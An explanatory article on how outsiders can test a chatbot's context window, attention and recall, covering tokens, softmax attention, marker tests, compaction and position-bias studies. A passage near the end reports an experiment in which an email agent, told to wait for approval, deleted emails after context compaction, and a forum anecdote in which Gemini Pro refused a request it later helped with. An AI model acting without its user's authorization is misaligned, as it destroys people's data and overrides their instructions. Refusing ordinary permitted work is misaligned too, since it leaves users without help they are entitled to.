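# What outside testing can reveal about a language model's context window and attention

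## What are a context window and attention, and what can a user see of either?

A large language model is a program that calculates, from the text it is given, how likely each word or fragment of a word is to come next. A chatbot's reply is produced by a long series of these predictions. The context window and attention govern what each prediction can draw on. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process in one request. Attention is the calculation by which the model, at each point in the text, takes in information from other points and gives some more weight than others.

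A person chatting with a model can't directly observe its context window or its attention. They see only the text they send and the text they get back, sometimes with a few numbers attached. A black-box test relies only on these inputs and outputs, while a white-box test involves reading or changing the model's internal activity. When people say a chatbot is "paying attention" to part of a prompt, they are usually relying on black-box evidence, but attention in the technical sense is an internal quantity.

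### From message to reply

Suppose a tenant uploads a lease to a chatbot, asks some general questions about it, and then types, "How much notice must I give?" The chat application assembles a much longer text around that question and sends the whole text to the model.

That text normally opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that users seldom get to read. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Even Anthropic's publication seems to be partial. In September 2026 Willison quoted Claude's description of its input, in which the published prompt is followed by notes on memory, tools for searching past chats, and rules for web search and creating files, depending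 on which features are on. A model's report about its own input is weaker evidence than a company document, but the model does need some instructions to use those features.

The earlier turns of the conversation come next. The model carries nothing over between requests, which OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls "independent and stateless", so the application or the company's server has to supply the earlier questions and answers again every time. It doesn't have to include everything. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and whether they receive that reasoning on the next turn depends on the version. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the GPT-5.6 models by default receive the available reasoning from earlier turns, while the models before them do not.

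The application may pass only part of the lease to the model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that Claude's projects, which hold collections of files, load only the relevant content. The model might then receive only three pages of a thirty-page lease. In a long conversation, the application may also have dropped older turns or replaced them with a summary.

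Software then splits the assembled text into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token can be a single character or a whole word such as "cat", and long words become several tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words for Gemini models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes how the software turns the chat's messages into one sequence of tokens, often with special tokens to mark whose turn it is.

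The model uses this sequence to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the draw is random, the tenant could ask the same question twice and get different answers. So a tester who wants to know whether a change to the prompt mattered has to run both versions many times.

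### The context window

All of this and the reply must fit into the context window. OpenAI defines the window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting input, output and reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a total of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. By Google's ratio, the total is roughly 630,000 to 840,000 English words, but this is only approximate because different models can split the same text differently. Some of the space goes to hidden reasoning that the user never reads, which OpenAI estimates can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

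Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the term a little differently, as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response". This makes the window the text itself, whereas OpenAI uses the term for a capacity. OpenAI's sense is better because a model with room for a million tokens may receive only two thousand on a given turn. Anthropic also warns in the same guide that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, so a large capacity does not guarantee that the model will use it well.

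The published context window can also differ between products that use the same model, so a limit that a user reaches in one product may not be the model's limit. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 500,000 tokens in its chat application and one million in Claude Code, its programming tool. It lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at one million tokens in the chat application and 500,000 in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product.

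### How attention works

Today's chat models build on the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then computes three more vectors from it, called a query, a key and a value. The model uses queries and keys to measure how well two tokens match, and values hold the information that passes from one token to another.

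For the token at position *i* and a token at position *j*, the match is a score:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the matching entries of the query and the key and adds up the results. The number $d_k$ is the length of these vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

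$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The output for position *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the tokens are "dogs", "chase" and "cats", and the attention scores for "cats" are 2 for "dogs", 1 for "chase" and 0 for "cats" itself. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for "cats" is then about 0.67 times the value vector for "dogs", plus 0.24 times the one for "chase", plus 0.09 times its own.

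Softmax gives every token it covers some weight above zero, and more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If the text held one more earlier token with a score of 0, the weight on "dogs" would drop from 0.67 to 0.61, even though the match between "dogs" and "cats" had not changed. So whether a model "attended to" a sentence has no simple yes or no answer.

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, use this fact in their study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 adds a group of learned numbers to every key, which shifts all the scores for a given token by the same amount and so has no effect on the weights. Two models could differ only in those numbers and behave identically on every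 input.

**Heads and layers.** The calculation so far describes one attention head. A transformer runs several heads in parallel and merges their outputs. Each head has its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values. The model then passes each vector through a small network and repeats the process in the next layer. The 2017 model had eight heads per attention step and six layers in the part that produces text. Heads can do different jobs. Kamoda and colleagues examined the learned numbers in GPT-2's first layer without running the model on any text. They found one head that links "iens" to a preceding "sap" (as in "sapiens") and "Jackson" to a preceding "Peter" or "Michael". Other heads in the same layer showed little of this pattern.

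The number of weights grows quickly. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a single head computes 500,500 of them, and 48 heads (eight in each of six layers) compute about 24 million. Anyone who describes the attention on a passage has to specify the head, the layer and the token at which the model is calculating, or explain how to average over them. From the second layer on, the vector at each position already includes information from other positions, so a weight on the position of one word is not a weight on that word alone.

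Chat models use **causal masking**, which means the calculation for each token uses only that token and earlier ones. The software enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. If the lease comes before the tenant's question, the model processes the lease without any information from the question. Only the tokens of the question and reply can draw on both. Some designs narrow the range further. Vaswani and colleagues suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens when inputs are very long. In such a layer, a distant passage would get no weight even if it were well inside the context window.

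The softmax formula doesn't depend on token order, so shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the output if their vectors stayed the same. Models therefore need a separate source of position information, called a position encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector, while GPT-2 learned a separate vector for every position. ALiBi instead lowers each score by a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens, which favors nearby text.

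### Levels of outside access

Outsiders can measure different things depending on how they access the model. Many companies offer both a chat application and a programming interface (API), which lets a developer's own software send requests to the model.

| Access | What the tester controls | What the tester observes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | Messages and uploaded files | The reply and occasional notices from the application |
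| API, text only | Most of the input and some settings | The reply, the reason it ended and token counts |
| API with log-probabilities | The same | Also the probabilities of the tokens in the reply and of some alternatives |
| Response times, through either route | The length and content of the request | The delay before the reply begins and the pace at which it arrives |

Using the API avoids most, but not all, of the hidden assembly that a chat application does. Anthropic inserts a line stating the total token budget at the start of conversations with some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adds an update after each tool use. Anthropic also offers an interface that lets developers reach Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains that this interface combines all system messages and puts them at the start of the conversation. If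 a tester used it to compare a system instruction in the middle of a conversation with the same instruction at the start, the model would receive the instruction at the start both times.

Most replies come with token counts. Google's interface reports separate figures for input, output, hidden reasoning, stored text that it reuses, and tools. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a reply used but doesn't show the raw reasoning.

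A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, so a probability of 0.5 appears as about −0.69. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* gives an example in which the model's most likely next words after "The" are generic, but words such as "diversity" and "food" rank near the top after "The best thing about living in Toronto is the". Log-probabilities help a tester detect small changes that are hard to see in the text. If a change to the prompt lowers the probability of a word from 0.95 to 0.80, most replies will still contain that word, and someone who reads only the text may need dozens of runs to notice any difference.

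Few of the newest commercial models still offer this level of access. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless they turn reasoning off, which is possible on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests to turn reasoning off, so the same rule leaves them without log-probabilities. Anthropic's compatibility interface ignores requests for log-probabilities. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two models in the title. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

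Users can measure response times, which give some information about input length. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the input's length. But response times also depend on many other things, including hidden reasoning and safety checks, which OpenAI warns can pause GPT-5.6's output for several seconds in the middle of a reply.

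### Three separate questions

When a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a lease requires and it answers "sixty days", the request sent to the model may have contained the notice clause, the whole lease, or only a summary from an earlier turn. Token counts can rule out some of these possibilities, since an input of 2,000 tokens cannot contain a 15,000-token lease. If the application has compacted the conversation, even the developer may be unable to read what replaced the original. OpenAI, for example, describes its compacted items as opaque and not intended for human readers.

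Influence is the change in the output that follows from a stated change to the input. If the tenant edits the clause to say thirty days, uploads the lease again and now gets "thirty days", the clause influenced the answer. The clause on pets may have reached the model just as fully without affecting the reply. Text can also influence the answer without reaching the model in its original form, if the model receives its content in a summary.

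The attention weights on a piece of text are the numbers $\alpha_{i,j}$ inside particular heads and layers. None of the four kinds of access in the table shows them. Someone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own computer can read them, but a large attention weight on the notice clause would not establish that the clause changed the answer.

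## Can a user find the context limit, by asking or by testing?

The tenant could start by asking the chatbot how much text it can take in. It will usually give a number, but that number may come from the model's training data, which mostly describes older models, or from text the company added to the conversation.

### Asking the model

It is fairer to ask a model how long the text in front of it is, since it could in principle work that out. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Context Language Models* because they wanted models to manage their own context, and a model needs some idea of how full its window is to decide when to shorten the text. They gave three models the same 50 prompts of varying length, asked for the number of tokens in each, and compared the answers with the lengths the providers reported.

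On the longer prompts, the models kept giving the same few answers, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. A figure like 9,800 looks like an actual count, so a user who got it once would have little reason to doubt it. The researchers suspect that the models picked up these figures from token counts in their training data. GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low.

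The estimates improved when the researchers wrote a token count into the prompt 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way through, and later hints helped more. The estimates could improve without the models getting better at counting, because a hint leaves fewer tokens to estimate. If a model reads "30,000 tokens so far" three quarters of the way through a 40,000-token prompt, it only has to estimate the last 10,000. A 50 percent error on that part would put its total off by 5,000 tokens, while the same percentage error after a hint at the one-quarter mark would put it off by 15,000.

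The budget line that Anthropic adds to some conversations is a hint of this kind. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a total of 1,000,000 tokens, and Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 a total of 200,000. So if a user asks one of these models for its limit and gets the right answer, the model may have repeated that line. A developer could check by adding a false budget of, say, 300,000 tokens to the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

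Even with a correct answer about the limit, a user doesn't know how much of the lease the model received. Asking a model what it paid attention to is even less useful, because the user can't check the answer.

### Published limits and error messages

Company documents are a better source than the model, though they go out of date quickly. The table below gives published limits for some of the main products. The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, and the figure for Gemini without a paid plan comes from Google. Google advertises a million tokens for paying Gemini users, and Simons (2026) compared that figure with users' experience in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*.

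| Product | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Instant | 16,000 on Free; 32,000 on Plus and Business; 128,000 on Pro and Enterprise |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Thinking | 256,000 on paid plans; 400,000 on Pro |
| OpenAI API with GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 |
| Gemini app | 32,000 without a paid plan; up to 1,000,000 on AI Pro and AI Ultra |
| Claude chat application with Opus 4.8 | 500,000 |
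| Claude API with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Claude API with Sonnet 4.5 | 200,000 |

The ChatGPT rows describe an older line-up. OpenAI has been rolling out GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT, according to its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. A third-party guide, AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), took newer figures from OpenAI's plan table in September. It lists 27,000 tokens on Free and 54,000 on Go, Plus and Business for models that answer without long reasoning. If that is right, a free user gets about one fortieth of GPT-6 Astra's API window. OpenAI's pricing page gives no number for the free plan, only "Limited memory and context".

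A published total can also overstate the room for input, because it may include output. The 256,000 tokens of GPT-5.5 Thinking consist of 128,000 for input and 128,000 for output, so a 200,000-token document would not fit. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, which has a published window of 400,000 tokens, consistently returned errors on inputs of 320,000 tokens but accepted inputs of 220,000. A similar split may explain the errors. OpenAI divides the 400,000-token window of GPT-5.5 Thinking into 272,000 for input and 128,000 for output, and if GPT-5.4-mini has the same division, the 320,000-token inputs exceeded its input limit.

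A developer can look for the limit by sending longer and longer requests through the API. On Claude 4.5 models and newer, Anthropic accepts a request even if the input plus the longest permitted reply would exceed the window. Earlier Claude models return an error for such a request. If a newer model's reply reaches the limit, it ends with the stop reason "model_context_window_exceeded". This is about the best evidence of a limit that an outsider can get, because the input and output tokens at that point should add up to roughly the size of the window.

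A request can fail for reasons other than the length of its text. Anthropic warns that a request with many images or large documents may hit the request size limit before it reaches the token limit. The context window can also depend on the hosting company. Opus 4.8 has a window of one million tokens on Anthropic's own API and on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but only 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry.

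### Testing with a marker

Chat applications often show no error or stop reason, so the tester has to work from the replies. For example, the tester can write a random code at the start of a new chat ("the storage code is 48271936"), add filler text of known length, and then ask for the code. If the model gives it correctly with 50,000 tokens of filler and never with 60,000, the model stops being able to recall the code somewhere between those lengths.

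Suppose the tester knows only that the limit lies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. Trying every length in steps of 1,000 would take about a thousand chats. It is much quicker to test the middle of the range, keep the half that must contain the limit, and repeat. After $n$ tests, the width of the remaining range is

$$\frac{999{,}000}{2^n}$$

which comes to about 976 tokens when $n = 10$.

A serious weakness of this method is that it never rechecks a result. Suppose the true limit is 800,000 tokens, but the model happens to give a wrong code in the first test, at 500,500 tokens. The tester then rules out everything above 500,500. The nine remaining tests all fall well within the true limit and succeed, so the search ends with a limit between about 499,500 and 500,500, roughly 300,000 tokens too low. The tester has no way to notice the error, because a true limit of 500,000 would also have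 produced one failure and nine successes.

Even occasional accidents like these can make a search give the wrong limit. A search for a limit of 800,000 includes five tests below the limit. If the model misses 5 percent of the codes it did receive, the chance that at least one of those tests gives the wrong result is about 23 percent.

The remedy is to repeat each test with a new code. A model has a one in a hundred million chance of guessing an eight-digit number, so one success in three attempts counts as a pass. Three misses in a row would happen by accident once in 8,000 times if the misses are independent. They may not be, because models can also get worse at recalling a detail as the text around it grows, even within the window.

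Each attempt also needs a new chat, because a correct answer puts the code back into the conversation, near the end. The tester should switch off any memory feature too, since it could bring back a code from an earlier chat. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) describes how these chatbots carry information from earlier conversations into later ones. The filler should go into the message itself, since an application may search an uploaded file and pass only parts of it to the model. The tester can also place another code near the end of the text, to check that the model will repeat one at all, and ask for a code that was never given, to see whether the model makes one up.

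In a chat application, a tester usually can't measure the context limit to within 1,000 tokens. The tester can count words, but by Google's ratio 100,000 English words could be 125,000 to 167,000 tokens. The system prompt, tool descriptions and space reserved for the reply also take up part of the window. The limit that a marker test finds for the user's own text can therefore be well below the published window, even when the published figure is correct.

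If the model returns the code, the code must have reached it in some form. The model could still be receiving the original message, or the application could have copied the code into a summary or retrieved it from storage. A failure is harder to interpret, because the application may have cut the message or the model may have received it and missed the code.

### What happens to old text

When a chat outgrows its context window, the application can end it or make room. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can work on a rolling "first in, first out" basis, in which each new message pushes out the oldest ones. With this **rolling deletion**, a tester would find a sharp boundary. The model would fail on every attempt to recall a code from the first message, but it could still quote a message just after the boundary word for word. Adding more text would move the boundary forward.

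Wang and colleagues included a simple version of this in their study of how systems shorten long conversations, keeping the five most recent turns and deleting the rest. In three sets of conversations of about 100,000 tokens, this method lost almost every instruction placed at the start. On a fourth set, records of AI agents fixing software, it kept 17.5 percent of the original instructions. The researchers noticed that the agents had sometimes restated an instruction while they worked, so it was still in the recent turns after the user's original message was deleted.

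**Compaction** replaces old messages with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, once the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), Claude summarizes the conversation and the API drops all earlier messages from later requests. A marker test on a model with a million-token window might therefore fail at 150,000 tokens.

Developers can read Claude's summary because the API returns it, but chat users usually have to judge from the replies. The typical sign of compaction is that the model still has the gist of the early conversation but not the exact wording, and that the surviving details differ between attempts because the model writes a new summary each time. A random code is unlikely to survive, because Anthropic's default instruction is to include whatever would help to continue the task, such as its current state and the next steps. A detail that matters to the task,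 such as the notice period in a lease, might well survive.

Telling the model to keep the text does not always work. Shao and colleagues gave agents running on GPT-5.4 a series of marked lines to preserve word for word, mixed with filler that they could delete. The agents had a 32,000-token limit, and the total input was up to 24 times that length. Systems that relied on summaries sometimes lost the lines or made up new ones. After compaction, a model may therefore confidently give a wrong code, so a tester should record wrong answers as well as failures to answer.

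Wang and colleagues measured how often compaction loses what they call side constraints. These are instructions, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", that apply for the rest of a session but aren't the task itself. The researchers added 15 of them, one at a time, to 50 long conversations from each of three sources, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each constraint was still present after compaction. On average, only 17 percent were, but the rate varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent in its best case and 6.7 percent in its worst.

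Retention depended on the conversation's length and on the constraint's position and wording. In conversations with a tool-using agent, retention reached about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations got longer. Most systems retained a constraint better when it came near the end of the conversation than at the start, although this did not hold for the agent conversations. When OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the summaries using Anthropic's instruction, introducing a constraint as important raised its retention in the agent conversations from 9 to 22 percent. So two testers could use the same product at the same length and get different results because one of them wrote "this is important" in front of the code.

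Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how little a user can conclude from behaviour. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until they approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then compacted the conversation and sent a message that prompted the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion. It then deleted emails in 30 sessions.

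In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the constraint, so the user who blamed compaction would usually have been right. But the summary had dropped it in 75 sessions altogether, and in the other 47 the agent deleted nothing. A user judging by the agent's behavior in those 47 sessions would have wrongly concluded that the instruction was still there. A user could also wrongly conclude that the instruction was gone, because the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the researchers restated the constraint in the first message after compaction.

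As a remedy, they had a small model collect the user's constraints in a separate list and add that list to each summary. This preserved more than 90 percent of the constraints. An application with such a list might pass a test that used a rule ("always answer in French") but fail a test of the same length that used a code.

**Retrieval** can bring back text that is no longer in the window, so recall can continue far beyond the limit. The application searches files or stored memories and adds whatever seems to match the current question. Recall that depends on the question's wording suggests retrieval. For example, "What was the storage code?" might bring back the right passage when "What number did I give you at the start?" does not. If the code comes back in a completely new chat, product memory is almost certainly the reason.

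Hidden reasoning can disappear from a chat long before the window is full. According to Anthropic, the Claude API removes the reasoning from earlier turns but keeps it while the model is waiting for the result of a tool. Shao and colleagues note that the default software for the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B also removes it, as does OpenAI's Chat Completions interface when it serves GPT-5.6 Sol. The interface, as well as the model, therefore affects what the model receives. If the tenant asks the chatbot to think of a number silently and reveal it on the next turn, the number may be gone even though every visible message is intact.

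Token counts can show that the reasoning was removed. Suppose the first request has 1,000 input tokens and the reply uses 5,000, of which 4,600 are reasoning. The tenant then sends a 100-token message. The next request should have about 1,500 input tokens if the reasoning was removed, or about 6,100 if it was kept.

### The Gemini complaints of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Simons reported on complaints that Google's Gemini app was losing track of conversations long before it reached the advertised million tokens. One user on X wrote that Gemini could accept a huge file with the first prompt, but that its memory of the conversation then dropped to about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, after which it lost earlier instructions and code. The user blamed a bottleneck in the "dynamic context window / KV cache for the chat".

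A KV cache stores the keys and values that the server has already computed for earlier tokens, so the server doesn't have to compute them again. In the standard arrangement that Shao and colleagues describe, losing part of the cache slows the server but loses no content, because the server can recompute the missing entries from the text. Some systems do discard cache entries permanently, so the user's explanation is possible. But nobody can see the cache from a chat window, and rolling deletion or a poor summary would have looked the same.

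A good first answer about a large file doesn't prove that the whole file fit into the context window, because the app may have searched the file and given the model only the relevant parts.

The complaint's two figures, 16,000 tokens and 25 to 30 messages, work out to roughly 530 to 640 tokens per message, so the observation fits a cap on messages as well as a cap on tokens. A user could easily check which it is by sending forty one-line messages, which would reach only the message cap, or five very long ones, which would reach only the token cap.

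Other users arrived at very different numbers. In *1M Token Context?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who wrote long stories with Gemini put the loss at 150,000 to 200,000 tokens. In an older thread, *Gemini for workspace context window is extremely small*, another user's tests gave about 13,900. These users measured in different ways and may have had different plans and model versions, but a single fixed limit would not produce such a spread.

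The comparison with AI Studio, Google's site for developers, is more informative. The user who wrote stories reported going past 500,000 tokens there, with the model still quoting phrases from the first messages. Some of the people Simons cites also found that AI Studio offered the full window. If the same model does well in AI Studio and badly in the Gemini app, the most likely cause is what the app sends to it. However, the user who wrote stories does not describe running the same conversation through both products, which a proper comparison would need.

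Several other explanations are possible. A chat under the 32,000-token limit for users without a paid plan would match the complaint much more closely, especially after hidden instructions and reasoning had used some of those tokens. In *New Model Levels (Fast/Thinking/Pro) Continue to Be a Problem*, a user reported that one of their chats had lost all messages older than about a week, which would mean that the text was missing from the app's records. On May 17, Google had also begun counting chat length toward each user's usage limits. This gives both Google and its users a reason to keep chats short, but it doesn't show that the app was cutting text.

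Some failures in long Gemini chats probably had nothing to do with missing text. A student who used Gemini to prepare for exams that June described one in *Looking for the right team to report a Gemini App long-conversation task*. The Pro model refused a request, the smaller Flash Lite model gave a fitting answer in the same chat, and Pro then refused again. After the student had several more exchanges with Flash Lite, Pro helped again. If the app had deleted the relevant messages, Flash Lite would have had trouble too, unless the app prepares the text differently for each model.

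An earlier forum post, *Significant Context Retention Degradation After Dec 4 "Deep Think" Update*, came closer to a controlled test. In the first turn, the user set a rule that made strawberries silver, then asked about a ripe strawberry in turn 16. Gemini described it as red and sometimes added that the session records started later. That remark suggests that the first turn was missing, but a model might also produce it after failing to apply a rule it did receive. The user sensibly listed possible causes only as hypotheses.

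Together, the complaints are good evidence that the Gemini app often failed to use early messages in long chats. They are weak evidence for a limit of 16,000 tokens, though a chat product could have a limit that low, since ChatGPT's free plan did with GPT-5.5 Instant. Testing recall of a few dozen random codes, using the same text in the Gemini app and AI Studio, would have been much more informative.

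Simons asked Google about the discrepancy but published the article without an answer. In July, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, asked users what the company should have fixed long ago. More than 1,700 people responded, and Woodward replied to the top ten requests. None of the requests listed in The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026) concerns the context limit.

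### What users believe about chat memory

Researchers have found other mistaken beliefs about what a chatbot retains, though it is hard to tell how common they are. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python for requests that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. They used language models to pick out candidates, checked them by hand, and found 450 conversations with at least one such request. The assistant had no user accounts and no memory between conversations.

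In nearly half of these (221), users assumed that the assistant could read web pages. They assumed that it could recall an earlier conversation in only eight. In another five, they typed something like "clear", apparently expecting this to wipe the session.

This does not show that users understand memory well. Someone who wrongly believes that the model still has all of a long chat has no reason to say so, and the study did not look for that belief. The researchers also point out that people may make impossible requests just to see what happens. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and many chat products have since gained memory across chats, so the same eight requests might be reasonable today.

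Interviews can reveal beliefs that chat logs don't show. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 people in China how they thought chatbot memory worked, with ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. Some thought the model trained itself further on their conversations, while others thought it selected or summarized what they had written. One participant thought the system added the earlier dialogue to each new question, which is close to how an ordinary chat works. Several admitted they had no clear idea, and an AI researcher in the group had never used the feature. The sample is too small to show how common these beliefs are.

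Some participants believed that memory lasted only as long as a single chat. According to the researchers, this belief leads users to open a new chat when a chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction. That works if the instruction was only in the old conversation, but if the product has saved it to memory, the new chat may begin with the same instruction.

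## Does a model recall recent text better than older text?

A tenant may notice that the chatbot gets the last few messages right and the start of the chat wrong. That could be a **recency effect**, meaning the model uses text near the end of its input better than the same text placed earlier. (A primacy effect is the same advantage for text near the start.) But rolling deletion and compaction produce the same pattern, because the application no longer sends the early text. To find a recency effect in the model itself, a tester needs inputs short enough for the application to send in full.

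### How to test recall by position

The tester can adapt the marker test by moving the code while keeping the filler, total length and question the same. In 20,000 tokens of filler, for example, the code goes near the start in one chat, in the middle in another and near the end in a third. The question always comes last. The tester then repeats all this with new codes and plots the share of correct answers against the code's position.

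Asking about earlier messages in an ordinary conversation is a much worse test. Suppose the tenant mentions the rent in passing in the second message and the landlord's deadline in the thirtieth, then asks for both, and the chatbot gives only the deadline. It may have recalled the deadline because it was more recent, because the tenant called it urgent or stated it more clearly, or because the chatbot had repeated it in a reply.

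Repeating text in a prompt can make a model much better at using it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to solve a school maths problem placed somewhere in a long prompt. Kimi k2.5 solved 40 percent of the problems that appeared once in the middle of an 8,000-token prompt, and 92 percent when they appeared there twice. When the researchers put the second copy at the end instead, all nine models scored within four percentage points of their score for a problem at the end alone. So if a chatbot restates an old fact in its latest reply, asking about that fact no longer tests recall of older text.

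### "Lost in the Middle"

The best-known test of this kind is in *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The researchers used a search tool to choose the others, which were on topic but didn't answer the question. They then moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list.

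The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, which came to about 3,000 tokens. MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B are open models.

| Passage with the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
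| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo is more accurate when the answer is near the beginning or end of the text than when it is in the middle, which some researchers attribute to attention itself. The model had also learned many of the answers in training, so it got 56.1 percent right with no passages. It did slightly worse when given passages with the answer in the tenth. Testers should use invented facts because a correct answer to a real question may not come from the text.

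These results do little to support the idea that models forget old text. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest with the oldest passage, more than 12 points above its score with the newest. LongChat-13B had a strong primacy effect and almost no recency effect. Claude-1.3's scores varied by only about four points across positions.

Liu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Accuracy rose when they replaced the on-topic wrong passages with random ones, but it still depended on position. The U shape also remained when they shuffled the wrong passages and told the models that the order was random.

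They also ran a simpler test, in which the model had to find a random identifier in a list and return the one paired with it. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, while a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger window fell to 45.6 percent at its worst position in a list of 300 pairs. When the researchers put the question before the list as well as after it, that model scored 100 percent. Causal masking is a plausible reason, because only the earlier copy of the question can affect how the model processes the list. The same change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions.

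*HELMET* (2024) tested recall of facts placed at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start, so the pattern looked more like a simple recency effect.

It is tempting to reduce such a curve to one number. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, define a "recency gap". If $p(d)$ is the chance of a correct answer when the fact is at depth $d$, with 0 for the start of the input and 1 for the end, the gap is

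$$\Delta_r = \operatorname{mean}_{\,0.75 < d \le 1}\, p(d) \; - \; \operatorname{mean}_{\,0 \le d \le 0.25}\, p(d)$$

A model that has trouble with the middle of its context can have a gap near zero even though it doesn't read the context evenly. In the table above, GPT-3.5-Turbo averages 66.5 percent at the first two positions, which fall in the first quarter, and scores 63.2 percent at the last. The gap is only about −3 points, even though accuracy varied by 22 points across positions, so a tester should report accuracy at every position tested.

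### Current models

The large models of 2026 show much smaller position effects on this kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage design with 500 questions, testing each at five positions. In English, the difference between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Most models still had a slight U shape, which was flatter for DeepSeek's models when they reasoned at length before answering.

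Even these small differences may overstate the effect. The gap between the highest and lowest of five scores is almost always above zero, even if position has no effect. If a model were 80 percent accurate at every position, and each position were tested with a different set of 500 questions, chance alone would produce a gap of about four points on average. Li and colleagues reduced this noise by using the same questions at every position, but a two-point gap still amounts to only about ten questions out of 500.

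The comparison with 2023 isn't exact either. Li and colleagues chose the distractor passages at random, which makes the correct one easier to spot. GPT-5.2 is also several versions behind OpenAI's current models. The effect was not small in every language, since DeepSeek-V4 had a difference of 6.2 points in Arabic.

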